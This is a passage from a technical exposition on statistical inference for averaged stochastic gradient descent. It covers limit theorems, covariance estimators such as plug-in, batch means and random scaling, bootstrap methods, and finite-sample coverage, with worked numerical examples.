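Σ(Δₖ₋₁ − Δₖ)/ηₖ = Δ₀/η₁ − Δₙ/ηₙ + ΣΔₖ(1/ηₖ₊₁ − 1/ηₖ),

where the last sum runs from 1 to n − 1. The error Δₙ is of order n^(−α/2) and 1/ηₙ is of order n^α, so Δₙ/ηₙ is of order n^(α/2). The terms of the last sum are of order k^(−α/2) · k^(α−1), so that sum is also at most of order n^(α/2). After division by √n, the boundary term is of order n^(−(1−α)/2), which tends to zero only if α < 1.

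The mean problem shows what happens at α = 1. With step size 1/k the iterates are running means, and averaging them gives observation i the weight

(1/n)(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n),

so the early observations count much more than the late ones. The variance of the average is very nearly 2σ²/n, twice that of the sample mean. With σ = 2 and n = 10,000, the standard error is 0.028 instead of 0.020, and an interval of plus or minus 0.039 has only about 83% coverage, however long the run.

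### Why α must exceed ½

By premise 4, the linearisation error rₖ is at most of order ‖Δₖ₋₁‖², which is of order k^(−α). The sum of these errors is of order n^(1−α). Dividing by √n gives a curvature term of order n^(½−α), which tends to zero only if α > ½.

The linearisation errors bias the average because they depend on the squared error of each iterate, which is positive on both sides of the target, so they do not cancel. Suppose that, near the target, a one-parameter objective has curvature 1, third derivative 1 and gradient variance 1, and that η = 1. The mean squared error of the k-th iterate is then about ηₖ/2, and the bias of the average is about a quarter of the mean step size. At α = ½ the mean step size is 2/√n, so the bias is 0.5/√n, while the standard error is 1/√n. The bias therefore stays at half a standard error as n grows, and the coverage of a nominal 95% interval tends to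 about 92%. With α below ½, the bias grows relative to the standard error and the coverage tends to zero.

If F is quadratic, the linearisation error is zero and this argument sets no lower limit on α.

Zhang and Xie measure how far the distribution of √n(θ̄ₙ − θ*) is from its normal limit. Their bound is of order n^(−(α−½)) + n^(−(1−α)), and they give examples where the distance is of this order. The boundary term is larger, of order n^(−(1−α)/2), but most of it comes from the last n^α or so observations, which have not yet had their full effect on the average. These are a fraction n^(α−1) of the data and change the covariance by a similar proportion. The bound falls fastest at α = ¾, where it is of order n^(−¼). This is slow, so the accuracy of intervals from runs of ordinary length has to be checked by simulation.

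### The noise term and the normal limit

Only the noise term (1/√n) Σξₖ is left. The ordinary central limit theorem does not apply to it, because ξₖ depends on θₖ₋₁ and so on all earlier observations. Instead of independence, the martingale central limit theorem requires that the covariance of ξₖ given the past converge on average to a fixed matrix, and that no single term dominate the sum.

Given the past, the covariance of ξₖ is the covariance of the gradient at θₖ₋₁. As the iterates approach θ*, it approaches S. The moment conditions on the gradient noise rule out a dominant term. The noise term therefore tends to N(0, S), and

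A√n(θ̄ₙ − θ*) → N(0, S).

Multiplying by A⁻¹ gives the theorem. This step requires the Hessian A to be invertible (premise 2). If A had a zero eigenvalue, the equation would give no information about the error along the corresponding eigenvector.

Late in the run ξₖ is close to −∇f(θ*, Zₖ), so the proof also gives the approximation

θ̄ₙ − θ* ≈ −(1/n) Σ A⁻¹∇f(θ*, Zₖ).

Averaged SGD and the minimiser of the empirical risk have the same leading error term, so when n is large, their estimates from the same data differ by much less than a standard error.

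According to *Stochastic approximation with averaging of the iterates*, results of this type hold essentially whenever single iterates are asymptotically normal in the classical sense. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), on a method for fine-tuning neural networks, uses the same argument under local regularity and stability conditions: it sums a linearised recursion and applies the martingale central limit theorem.

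### What the last iterate loses

Under the same conditions and step sizes, Wei and colleagues show that the last iterate satisfies

n^(α/2)(θₙ − θ*) → N(0, ηV₀), where AV₀ + V₀A = S.

With one parameter, V₀ = S/(2A). The variance is then about ηS/(2An^α) for the last iterate and S/(A²n) for the average, so the last iterate's variance is larger by a factor of about ηAn^(1−α)/2. With ηA = 1 and α = ¾, this factor is 5 after 10,000 steps and about 16 after a million.

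The last iterate can match the average if α = 1, but only with the right constant η. For steps η/k, the covariance that Zhang and Xie derive reduces, with one parameter, to a variance of

(S/(A²n)) · (ηA)²/(2ηA − 1), provided that ηA > ½.

The second factor is 1 when η = 1/A and larger for every other η. It is 1.33 when η is twice 1/A and 5.3 when η is ten times 1/A. If ηA is below ½, the effect of the starting point fades more slowly than 1/√n and eventually dominates the error, as happens in the mean problem when its loss is multiplied by 0.1.

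With several parameters, one constant cannot suit every direction. Suppose the curvature is 1 in one direction and 100 in another. The constant η = 1 is ideal in the first direction, but in the second the factor is 10,000/199, or about 50, so the standard error is about 7 times larger than necessary. A smaller η would help in the second direction, but η must stay above ½ because of the first. Multiplying each gradient by A⁻¹ would solve the problem, but SGD does not compute A.

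Averaging avoids this choice. With α below 1, the steps eventually become long enough for every curvature, and averaging removes the extra noise that longer steps cause. Dippon and Renz (1997) report the same advantage for a related class of algorithms in *Weighted Means in Stochastic Approximation of Minima*. The user does not need to know a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and the asymptotic mean squared error equals that of an adaptive Newton-type method.

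Wei and colleagues find that averaging only the last fraction κ of the iterates multiplies the limiting covariance by 1/κ, so averaging only the second half of the run makes the standard error 41% larger than averaging all of it. Polynomial-decay averaging gives later iterates more weight through a parameter γ ≥ 1 and multiplies the covariance by (γ + 1)²/(2γ + 1), which is 4/3 for γ = 1 and 16/7 for γ = 3. Discarding a fixed number of early iterates does not change the limiting covariance, because their share of the run tends to zero.

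### A regression with unequal noise

Suppose that y = θ*x + ε, where x is standard normal and the noise ε has mean zero and variance x². Observations far from x = 0 are noisier, as when the spread of household spending grows with income. The loss is ½(θx − y)², and the SGD update is

θₖ = θₖ₋₁ − ηₖxₖ(xₖθₖ₋₁ − yₖ).

The second derivative of the loss is x², so A = E[x²] = 1. At θ* the gradient is −xε, so

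S = E[x²ε²] = E[x² · x²] = E[x⁴] = 3,

because the fourth moment of a standard normal variable is 3. The sandwich covariance is 3, and with n = 10,000 the standard error is √3/100 = 0.0173.

The usual regression formula assumes that the noise variance is the same for every x. It uses the average noise variance, E[ε²] = E[x²] = 1, and gives a standard error of 1/100 = 0.0100. This is too small because observations with large |x| have the most influence on the slope and are also the noisiest. A nominal 95% interval based on this standard error extends 0.0196 on either side of the estimate and contains the true slope about 74% of the time. The correct interval extends 0.0339. More data would not improve the 74% coverage, because the usual standard error and the correct one shrink at the same rate.

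The conditions of the proof are easy to check here. The objective is quadratic, so rₖ = 0. The noise term is

ξₖ = (1 − xₖ²)Δₖ₋₁ + xₖεₖ,

and its variance given the past is 2Δₖ₋₁² + 3, which tends to 3 as the iterates converge.

In the same run, with η = 1 and α = ¾, the variance of the last iterate is approximately 1.5/n^(¾) = 0.0015, so its standard error is 0.039, more than twice that of the average. The last iterate would need about 85,000 observations to be as precise as the average is with 10,000.

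### Why the theorem alone gives no interval

The calculation above used the distribution of x and the variance of ε at every x, which a user does not know. An average of 2.013 after 10,000 steps could come from a population with constant noise variance 1, where the standard error is 0.0100, or from one with noise variance x², where it is 0.0173. In both cases, the theorem gives the correct interval only in terms of A and S, which are expectations over an unknown distribution, evaluated at the unknown θ*.

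A confidence interval can use an estimate of the sandwich covariance in place of the true matrix if the estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true matrix as n grows. By Slutsky's theorem, the normal limit is then unchanged, so the interval still has the correct coverage in the limit. Burkholder (1956), in *On a Class of Stochastic Approximation Processes*, already obtained results that allow asymptotic confidence intervals "free of unknowns" for a class of procedures that includes the Robbins-Monro method. For averaged SGD, the estimate must come from the run's gradients and iterates if the user does not store the data.

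## Estimating the covariance from the SGD run itself

Write V for the sandwich covariance A⁻¹SA⁻¹ and V̂ for an estimate of it. The limit theorem then gives the 95% interval

θ̄ₙ,ⱼ ± 1.96 √(V̂ⱼⱼ/n)

for the j-th parameter, the form that appears in Zhu, Chen and Wu (2020), in *Online Covariance Matrix Estimation in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. The corresponding formulas in Chen and colleagues omit the division by n, evidently a slip, and anyone who copies them literally gets intervals √n times too long.

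Some methods compute a V̂ that converges to V. Others replace V̂ under the square root with a quantity that is proportional to V but stays random however long the run is, and they compensate by using a number larger than 1.96.

### Running averages of Hessians and gradient products

The plug-in estimator treats A and S separately. During the run, Chen and colleagues keep two averages,

Aₙ = (1/n) Σ ∇²f(θᵢ₋₁, Zᵢ) and Sₙ = (1/n) Σ ∇f(θᵢ₋₁, Zᵢ) ∇f(θᵢ₋₁, Zᵢ)ᵀ,

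and compute Aₙ⁻¹SₙAₙ⁻¹ when they want an interval. Each term in these averages uses the iterate that is current when the observation arrives, so the user can discard the observation at once.

The early terms have little effect on Sₙ, even though they come from iterates far from θ*. In the regression with unequal noise, where A = 1 and S = 3, the squared gradient at an iterate with error Δ averages 3 + 3Δ². With η = 1 and α = ¾, the 3Δ² term adds about 0.02 to Sₙ over 10,000 steps, while sampling error in Sₙ is about 0.17 if the noise is normal given x. The plug-in standard error typically differs from the true value of 0.0173 by 2 or 3%.

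Since Aₙ is random, it could have an eigenvalue close to zero, which would make its inverse very large. Chen and colleagues prevent this by thresholding the eigenvalues of Aₙ, raising any below a small constant δ to δ, where δ must be smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of A. The bound on the expected error relies on this step, but they left it out of their experiments, and Aₙ was always invertible.

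They prove that the expected error of the plug-in estimator is at most of order n^(−α/2). The proof assumes the conditions of the limit theorem and that the Hessian changes between two parameter values by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. The method needs a Hessian for every observation, storage for two d × d matrices, and a matrix inversion that takes on the order of d³ operations. In linear regression the Hessian is aaᵀ, which takes little computation. In quantile regression, as Zhu, Chen and Wu point out, the loss has no Hessian.

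### Batch means on sixteen coin tosses

Batch means use only the iterates, so a user can apply them to the output of existing code. The user cuts the path into consecutive blocks, or batches, averages the iterates in each one, and treats these averages as independent estimates of θ*. If a batch of length b is long enough, its average has variance of about V/b. With one parameter and M batches of equal length, an estimate of V is therefore b times the sample variance of the batch averages:

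V̂ = (b/(M − 1)) Σ (uₘ − θ̄ₙ)²,

where uₘ is the average of batch m.

A short path shows how this works. Take the mean problem with coin tosses as data, where heads gives an observation of +2 and tails gives −2. The mean is 0 and σ = 2, so V = 4. With step size 0.5 and a start at 0, each iterate is halfway between the previous iterate and the new observation. Suppose that sixteen tosses give these iterates:

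| Tosses | Iterates | Batch average |
|---|---|---|
| H H T H | 1.00, 1.50, −0.25, 0.88 | 0.78 |
| T T T H | −0.56, −1.28, −1.64, 0.18 | −0.83 |
| H H H T | 1.09, 1.54, 1.77, −0.11 | 1.07 |
| T H T T | −1.06, 0.47, −0.76, −1.38 | −0.68 |

The average of all sixteen iterates is 0.09. The four batch averages differ from it by 0.69, −0.91, 0.99 and −0.77. The squares of these differences add up to 2.88, and V̂ = (4/3) × 2.88 = 3.84. The same path gives quite different answers for other batch lengths:

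| Batch length | Number of batches | V̂ on this path | Average V̂ over a very long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.28 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.84 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.19 | 3.34 |

Using batches of length 1 wrongly treats the iterates as independent. The correlation between iterates halves with every step, so batches of two still depend heavily on their neighbours, and V̂ is too small. The result for batches of four is close to 4 partly by luck, as the last column shows. With batches of eight, the estimate depends on the difference between two numbers that happened to be close.

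The same conflict arises in longer runs. For the earlier run of 10,000 steps with step size 0.1, this table gives the random error as the standard deviation of V̂ divided by its average.

| Batch length | Number of batches | Average V̂ (true value 4) | Random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.21 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 6% |
| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.96 | 47% |

In an SGD run with step size η and curvature λ, the correlation between iterates decays over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 10 here. When the batch length b is longer than that, V̂ underestimates V by a fraction of about 10/b. V̂ misses more than half of the variance with batches of 10 steps and about a tenth with batches of 100.

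### Batches that grow with the run

With decreasing steps, the memory lengthens during the run. Chen and colleagues approximate the correlation between iterates j and k by exp(−λ Σηᵢ), where the sum runs over the steps between them and λ is the smallest curvature. Two iterates are therefore nearly independent when the step sizes between them add up to a large number. They choose batches over which the step sizes have the same sum, which makes the batches longer and longer. With M batches after an initial one, batch k ends at iterate

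n · ((k + 1)/(M + 1))^(1/(1−α)).

For α just above ½, the exponent is about 2. With n = 10,000 and M = 10, the initial batch is the first 83 iterates, which the method discards because they may be far from θ*. The next batch has 248 iterates and the last has 1,736. If η = 0.5 and the curvature is 1, the memory at the end of the run is 200 steps, so the last batch is almost nine times as long. The estimator weights the squared deviation of each batch average by the batch's length.

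More batches reduce the random error, and longer batches reduce the correlation between batches. Chen and colleagues balance the two by using about n^((1−α)/2) batches, and prove that the expected error of V̂ is then at most of order n^(−(1−α)/4). When α is close to ½, this bound is about n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as many observations. For the same α, the bound for the plug-in estimator is about n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many.

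The batch boundaries depend on n, so the user must know the length of the run in advance or recompute everything when more data arrive. Zhu, Chen and Wu remove this restriction. They fix a list of starting points a₁, a₂, … that does not depend on n, and at each step i they form the block from the latest starting point up to i. If the starting points are 1, 4, 9 and so on, the blocks are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {4, 5} and so on. Let Wᵢ be the sum of the iterates in block i and lᵢ its length. With one parameter, the estimate is

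V̂ = Σ(Wᵢ − lᵢθ̄ₙ)² / Σlᵢ.

The denominator is right because a sum over lᵢ iterates has variance of about lᵢV when the block is long. Every new observation changes θ̄ₙ and hence every term, but expanding the square gives

ΣWᵢ² − 2θ̄ₙ ΣlᵢWᵢ + θ̄ₙ² Σlᵢ²,

so the user only has to keep a few running sums. For the full matrix, each update costs on the order of d² operations. Separate intervals for the d parameters need only the diagonal, which costs on the order of d.

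Zhu, Chen and Wu recommend starting points that grow like m^(2/(1−α)), and prove that these give the same n^(−(1−α)/4) bound as the method that needs n in advance. The bound is not always sharp. For the mean problem, they derive the exact order of the typical error for a version with non-overlapping blocks. With the best spacing, this order is n^(−(1−α)/3).

An estimate that is always up to date also provides a stopping rule. Zhu, Chen and Wu suggest ending the run once the interval for every parameter is short enough. In the mean problem with σ = 2, an interval of plus or minus 0.01 requires about 154,000 observations. Batch means tend to underestimate V early in a run, which can make the rule stop the run too soon.

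### Reducing the bias of batch means

The batches in *On the Utility of Equal Batch Sizes for Inference* (2023) all have the same length. The length has to suit the end of the run, where the memory is longest, so it is greater than necessary at the beginning. In return, merging neighbouring pairs gives a second set of equal batches, and Singh and Shukla use the two sets to correct the bias. The shortfall of V̂ is roughly proportional to 1/b, so doubling the length halves it, and the combination

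2V̂(2b) − V̂(b)

nearly removes it. This is the lugsail correction. In the run with step size 0.1, batches of 100 give 3.62 on average and batches of 200 give 3.81, and 2 × 3.81 − 3.62 = 4.00. The corrected estimate is noisier and can even be negative when there are few batches.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Covariance Matrix Estimation in Stochastic Gradient Descent Through Bias Reduction*, replace the squared batch sums altogether. They start from an exact identity. If δᵢ is the deviation of iterate i from its mean, then

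n Var(θ̄ₙ) = (1/n) Σ E[2δᵢ(δ₁ + … + δᵢ) − δᵢ²],

because multiplying each deviation by the sum of those up to it counts every pair once. Their estimator replaces the sum δ₁ + … + δᵢ by a sum over a window of the most recent iterates, and it subtracts θ̄ₙ from each iterate instead of the unknown mean. This loses only the correlations that reach beyond the window, and these decay exponentially. A window of 50 iterates in the run with step size 0.1 leaves a bias of 0.02, while batches of 50 leave a bias of 0.75.

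The window still has to grow faster than the memory. In the mean problem, Wei and colleagues show that a window of order i^α, proportional to the memory at step i, leaves a bias that never vanishes. A window of order i^α log i is enough if its constant is larger than 1/η. The expected error is then at most of order n^(−(1−α)/2)√(log n), or about n^(−1/4) for α close to ½. They prove that this rate is exact for a simplified version in the mean problem. The proof assumes that the gradient noise has a finite eighth moment. Like the lugsail estimate, this estimate can be negative in short runs.

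Their simulations also show how hard V is to estimate. In a linear regression with 5 coefficients, V is the identity matrix, whose Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is 2.24. After 60,000 observations, the error had norm 1.21 with the new estimator and 1.65 with the non-overlapping online batch-means estimator. Spread evenly over the 25 entries, an error of 1.21 is about 0.24 per entry, so a standard error could easily be off by 10%.

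### A fixed number of batches, and random scaling

An interval does not need a consistent estimate of V. When someone computes a t-interval from ten measurements, their sample variance is quite inaccurate, and the t-distribution accounts for that. The same device works for batches. If the number of batches m stays fixed while their length grows, the batch averages become independent normal variables with variance V/b. Singh and Shukla show that with equal batches

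(θ̄ₙ,ⱼ − θⱼ*) / √(sⱼ²/m),

where sⱼ² is the sample variance of the batch averages of parameter j, tends to a t-distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. Both the numerator and the denominator are proportional to √Vⱼⱼ, which cancels. The four batches of coin tosses have a sample variance of 0.96, so the interval is 0.09 ± 3.18 × 0.49, or about ±1.56.

*On Constructing Confidence Region for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zhu and Dong, 2019) had used the same cancellation for all parameters jointly. Computing the region requires inverting the sample covariance matrix of the batch averages, so the number of batches must exceed the number of parameters. The method also allows unequal batches, with critical values found by simulation. With ten batches and one parameter, the 95% cut-off for the squared statistic is 5.12 for equal batches and 2.93 for growing ones. The lower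 cut-off does not necessarily give a shorter interval, because the short early batches inflate the sample variance. Both papers assume bounded gradient noise, which rules out a regression with normal errors, although both use that model in their simulations.

Random scaling, proposed by Lee, Liao, Seo and Shin (2022), uses every partial sum of the path in place of a few batches. Zhu, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *High Confidence Level Inference is Almost Free using Parallel Stochastic Optimization*, describe the method. With one parameter, let Tₛ be the sum of the first s iterates and compute

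R = (1/n²) Σ (Tₛ − sθ̄ₙ)²,

where the sum runs over s from 1 to n. Each term measures how far the path of partial sums strays from the straight line that joins its two ends. Expanding the square again leaves a few running sums to update. The interval is

θ̄ₙ ± 6.75 √(R/n).

As n grows, the partial sums of the errors θᵢ − θ*, divided by √n, behave like √V times a Brownian motion W, the continuous limit of a random walk. Their endpoint gives √n(θ̄ₙ − θ*) → √V · W(1), and R tends to V times the integral of (W(r) − rW(1))² over r from 0 to 1. The ratio

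√n(θ̄ₙ − θ*)/√R → W(1) / √(∫(W(r) − rW(1))² dr)

no longer contains V. Its distribution has heavier tails than the normal, and 6.75 is its 97.5% point. Most of the difference from 1.96 is only a matter of units, because R averages V/6. The remainder is the price for not knowing V, and it makes the interval about 30% longer on average than one that uses the true V.

On the coin tosses, R = 0.23 and the interval is 0.09 ± 0.81. This is shorter than the ±0.98 from the true V because R happened to be small on this path. The argument requires the whole path of partial sums to converge, whereas the limit theorem for averaged SGD covers only the endpoint. Zhu and Dong prove convergence of the whole path for strongly convex objectives under their bounded-noise condition.

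### Several independent runs, and runs that branch

A user can split the data to get exactly independent runs instead of nearly independent batches. Zhu, Lou and colleagues divide N observations among K separate SGD runs, average the K estimates and use their spread to compute a t-interval with K − 1 degrees of freedom. The runs never communicate, and the only extra work is computing one sample variance per parameter at the end. The method applies to any stochastic algorithm whose output is asymptotically normal, whatever its covariance.

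They recommend about six runs, because t/√K, where t is the critical value, hardly falls after that. This criterion holds the length of each run fixed. If N is fixed instead, the runs get shorter as K grows, and the interval length is proportional to t alone, which is 4.30 for three runs, 2.57 for six, 2.26 for ten and 2.09 for twenty. Six is a reasonable choice by this measure too. More runs also increase the risk of bias, because each run starts from scratch and averaging does not remove an error that all runs share.

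*Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* notes that earlier work on covariance estimators typically proved convergence rates for V̂ but only asymptotic validity for the intervals. Zhu, Lou and colleagues do bound the coverage error, and for averaged SGD with α = ¾ and well-behaved noise, their bound is of order n^(−1/16), where n is the length of each run. At n = 10,000 that factor is still 0.56, so the bound guarantees convergence but gives little information about coverage at practical run lengths.

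HiGrad (Su and Zhu, 2018) is a compromise between one long run and several short ones. As Lam and Wang describe it, the algorithm runs SGD for a while, starts several threads from the result on fresh data, and may split each thread again until the data run out. It computes the confidence interval from the estimates at the ends of the final branches.

Two leaves are correlated because they share the observations of their common trunk, but the correlation does not depend on the unknown V. Suppose a trunk of 1,000 observations splits into two branches of 1,000 each, and each leaf averages the trunk's mean with its own branch's mean. To leading order, each of these means is an average of independent terms with covariance V, so each leaf has variance V/2,000, the two leaves have covariance V/4,000, and their correlation is ½ for any model. Because the correlation is known, the user can form a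 t-statistic with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of leaves.

The threads share a trunk, so they don't each have to start from scratch. However, HiGrad replaces the original SGD run instead of adding to it, and Zhu and Dong point out that the user has to choose the shape of the tree and how to allocate the data.

### Perturbed copies of the run

The multiplier bootstrap of Fang, Xu and Yang (2018) imitates the collection of new data sets without storing any data. Alongside the main run, the user maintains B copies, and copy b follows

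θₖ⁽ᵇ⁾ = θₖ₋₁⁽ᵇ⁾ − ηₖ Wₖ⁽ᵇ⁾ ∇f(θₖ₋₁⁽ᵇ⁾, Zₖ),

where the random weights Wₖ⁽ᵇ⁾ are independent of the data and of one another, with mean 1 and variance 1. One simple choice is 0 or 2 with equal probability, so that each copy ignores about half of the observations and takes a double step on the others.

The linear approximation from the limit theorem explains why the copies have the right spread. The main average satisfies θ̄ₙ − θ* ≈ −(1/n) Σ A⁻¹∇f(θ*, Zₖ), and the average of a copy satisfies the same relation with a weight on each term. Mean 1 matters here because it leaves the target and the curvature A unchanged on average. Subtracting one relation from the other gives

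θ̄ₙ⁽ᵇ⁾ − θ̄ₙ ≈ −(1/n) Σ (Wₖ⁽ᵇ⁾ − 1) A⁻¹∇f(θ*, Zₖ).

With the data held fixed, only the weights vary. Each weight has variance 1, so the covariance of the right-hand side is (1/n²) Σ A⁻¹∇f(θ*, Zₖ)∇f(θ*, Zₖ)ᵀA⁻¹, which is close to V/n. The copies therefore scatter around θ̄ₙ the way θ̄ₙ scatters around θ*.

The user can take the standard deviation of the copies as the standard error, or use their quantiles as the ends of a confidence interval. *Scalable inference in functional linear regression with streaming data* (2023) constructs intervals both ways for a model whose unknown parameter is a function. Its method requires bounded weights.

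Every copy needs its own gradient for every observation. Fang, Xu and Yang used 200 copies for regressions with 10 or 20 parameters, which Lam and Wang count as 200 times the computation of the SGD run. The usual proof lets the number of copies, B, grow to infinity, but *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* shows that a fixed B is enough. If the main run's error and the deviations of 39 copies are independent draws from the same distribution, the main run's error is equally likely to take any of the 40 ranks. It therefore lies between the smallest and largest of the copies' deviations with probability 38/40 = 95%. A two-sided 95% interval of this kind needs at least 39 copies. An interval from so few copies has the right coverage, but its length varies more from run to run.

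Lam and Wang need far fewer copies because they also use the normality of the errors. Their online method uses the same perturbed updates, with exponential weights of mean 1. In the limit, the main error θ̄ₙ − θ* and the B deviations θ̄ₙ⁽ᵇ⁾ − θ̄ₙ are independent normal variables with the same covariance. The standard error is the root mean square of the B deviations, and the critical value comes from the t-distribution with B degrees of freedom. Coverage is exact in the limit even for B = 1, but the critical value for a 95% interval is then 12.7, which makes the interval on average about five times as long as one that uses the true V. With B = 3 it is about 50% longer, and with B = 10 about 11% longer.

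The offline version reruns SGD on data sets drawn with replacement from the stored observations. The resulting estimates scatter around the minimiser of the empirical risk. The user has not computed that minimiser, so the formula measures the estimates' spread around their average instead. This uses up one degree of freedom, so B must be at least 2.

The algorithm can be run on problems that its proof doesn't cover. *Resampling Stochastic Gradient Descent Cheaply*, the conference version of the paper, assumes that the Hessian of the loss on each observation has eigenvalues above a fixed positive number. In linear regression that Hessian is aaᵀ, which has rank one, so the assumption fails whenever there are two or more coefficients. The limit theorem only needs curvature in the expected loss.

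### Costs and guarantees side by side

The table is for a user who wants a separate interval for each of d parameters. The last column compares the limiting average length of a 95% interval with the length when V is known.

| Method | Hessian | Extra gradients per observation | Memory | What is proved | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Yes | 0 | order d² | Error of V̂ at most of order n^(−α/2) | 1 |
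| Growing batches | No | 0 | order d | Error of V̂ at most of order n^(−(1−α)/4) | 1 |
| Online overlapping blocks | No | 0 | order d | Same as for growing batches, without knowing n | 1 |
| Sliding windows | No | 0 | order d | Error of V̂ at most of order n^(−(1−α)/2)√(log n) | 1 |
| Ten equal batches | No | 0 | order d | Exact coverage in the limit; V not estimated | 1.12 |
| Random scaling | No | 0 | order d | Exact coverage in the limit; V not estimated | 1.30 |
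| Six parallel runs | No | 0 | 6 runs | Bound on the coverage error; V not estimated | 1.25 |
| HiGrad | No | 0 | one run per leaf | Exact coverage in the limit; V not estimated | Depends on the tree |
| Multiplier bootstrap, B = 200 | No | 200 | 200 runs | Exact coverage in the limit | 1.00 |
| Few-resample bootstrap, B = 3 | No | 3 | 3 runs | Exact coverage in the limit; V not estimated | 1.50 |

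The methods with relative length 1 reach that length only when V̂ is accurate, and the Hessian-free ones converge slowly. Unlike the shorter intervals, the longer ones allow for error in the variance estimate.

All of the proofs need the strong convexity assumed by the limit theorem, or conditions that supply the same four premises. The plug-in estimator uses the curvature explicitly, so it would show an eigenvalue near zero unless thresholding hid it. Batch means and random scaling return a number whether or not these conditions hold.

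The memory column changes if the user wants an interval for an arbitrary combination of parameters chosen after the run, because this requires the whole covariance matrix. Wang, Du and Na (2026), in *Inference of Online Newton Methods with Nesterov's Accelerated Sketching*, argue that a user who accepts order d² computation for inference might as well use it to take better steps. They average the Hessians as the plug-in estimator does, but use the average at every step to rescale the gradient, as in Newton's method. Solving the linear system exactly would take order d³ operations per step, so they solve it approximately with random projections, which keeps the computation at order d².

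With exact solutions, the last iterate's error divided by the square root of the step size has the same limiting covariance V as the averaged SGD error multiplied by √n. The approximate solver takes a fixed number of inner steps, so the randomness it adds does not vanish, and the limiting covariance depends on the projections as well as on A and S. Wang and colleagues estimate this covariance from the iterates and prove that the estimate is consistent.

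## How accurate the intervals are at finite run lengths

Most of the guarantees so far hold in the limit of a long run. In a run of ordinary length, an interval can be short and still have the wrong coverage, because width and coverage improve at different rates. The width is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. In nonlinear models, the best general bound on the coverage error (the gap between actual and nominal coverage) shrinks only as n^(−1/4). Between 10,000 and 100 million observations, an interval becomes 100 times shorter, while the bound falls by a factor of 10.

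### Coverage in simulations

Chen and colleagues fitted linear and logistic regressions by averaged SGD on 100,000 observations, with α = 0.501, and repeated each experiment 500 times. The table gives the average coverage, in per cent, of their nominal 95% intervals for independent standard normal inputs. The batch-means method used about 18 batches of increasing size. The "true V" columns use the limiting variance itself, which for logistic regression was computed from a million fresh observations.

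| Coefficients | Linear: plug-in | Linear: batch means | Linear: true V | Logistic: plug-in | Logistic: batch means | Logistic: true V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 87.4 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 91.5 |
| 20 | 95.0 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 95.0 | 90.2 | 90.4 |
| 100 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 87.9 | 94.7 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| 200 | 94.8 | 93.0 | 88.1 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 92.1 |

Coverage changed little with the number of coefficients. Correlated inputs gave similar coverage, between 94.2% and 95.2% for the plug-in estimator and between 88.6% and 94.3% for batch means.

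Surprisingly, the intervals that use the true V have poor coverage. They have exactly the width that the limit theorem prescribes, so after 100,000 steps the averaged estimate must still scatter more widely than it does in the limit. If its errors are normal and centred on the target, a coverage of 87.4% implies a standard deviation 28% above the limiting value. The plug-in intervals did better because they were 12 to 20% longer, so some of their accuracy comes from overestimating V, which offsets the extra scatter. Early iterates far from the target are a plausible cause of both the extra scatter and the overestimate, since they enter the average and the plug-in matrices.

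An interval can fail even when V is estimated accurately. *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) compares intervals for the coefficient of age at a sample size of 65,536, in a problem with a condition number of 15,000. With batches of 16 observations per step, coverage was 93% with either the true V or the plug-in estimator, 91% with batch means and 92% with random scaling. With batches of 2,048, beyond the point where the normal approximation for SGD breaks down, the intervals based on the true V and the plug-in estimator never contained the target. The coefficient estimate was many limiting standard errors away from the target, so V no longer described the error, although the plug-in method still estimated V correctly. Batch means and random scaling still reached 91% and 100% coverage, but only because their intervals were 4.8 and 7.8 times as wide as the limiting interval.

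### How fast the normal approximation improves

Let D be the largest difference, over all intervals, between the probability that √n(θ̄ₙ − θ*) falls in the interval and the probability that the limiting normal distribution assigns to it. A confidence interval built with the true V then has a coverage error of at most D. With several parameters, D is defined over all convex regions instead of intervals.

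For smooth, strongly convex objectives, *Gaussian Approximation and Multiplier Bootstrap for Stochastic Gradient Descent* proves a bound on D of the same form as Zhang and Xie's. D is at most of order

n^(−(α−½)) + n^(−(1−α)).

The two terms balance at α = ¾. The first is the bias from the linearisation error, and the second arises because the variance of √n θ̄ₙ at finite n differs from V. The objective θ²/2 with normal gradient noise isolates the second effect. If the run starts at the target, the average is exactly normal at every n, and the only error comes from using V as the variance of √n θ̄ₙ.

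The multiplier bootstrap avoids the second term. Its perturbed copies go through the same finite run as the main estimate, so their spread reflects the variance at that run length instead of V. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bootstrap distribution differs from the true one by at most order n^(−(α−½)). This bound approaches n^(−1/2) as α approaches 1, and the result also covers α = 1. In the mean problem with step size 1/k, where an interval based on V has 83% coverage, a bootstrap interval is about 41% longer and has approximately the right coverage.

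These bootstrap rates depend on restrictive assumptions. The gradient noise must have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, with the same bound at every parameter value. That excludes linear regression with random inputs, where the noise grows as the parameters move away from their target values. The random weights must also stay above a positive constant, which rules out the simple choice of drawing each weight as either 0 or 2.

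*Sharp Gaussian approximation for Polyak–Ruppert averaged linear stochastic approximation* (Butyrin, Moulines and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap for problems whose gradient is linear in the parameters, such as least squares. Its theorem requires bounded data and allows weights of 0 or 2. A linear gradient has no linearisation error, so only the variance mismatch remains, and D is exactly of order n^(−(1−α)) in every fixed problem of this kind. The best rate is n^(−1/2), at α = ½. The bootstrap reaches n^(−1/2) whenever ½ ≤ α < 1.

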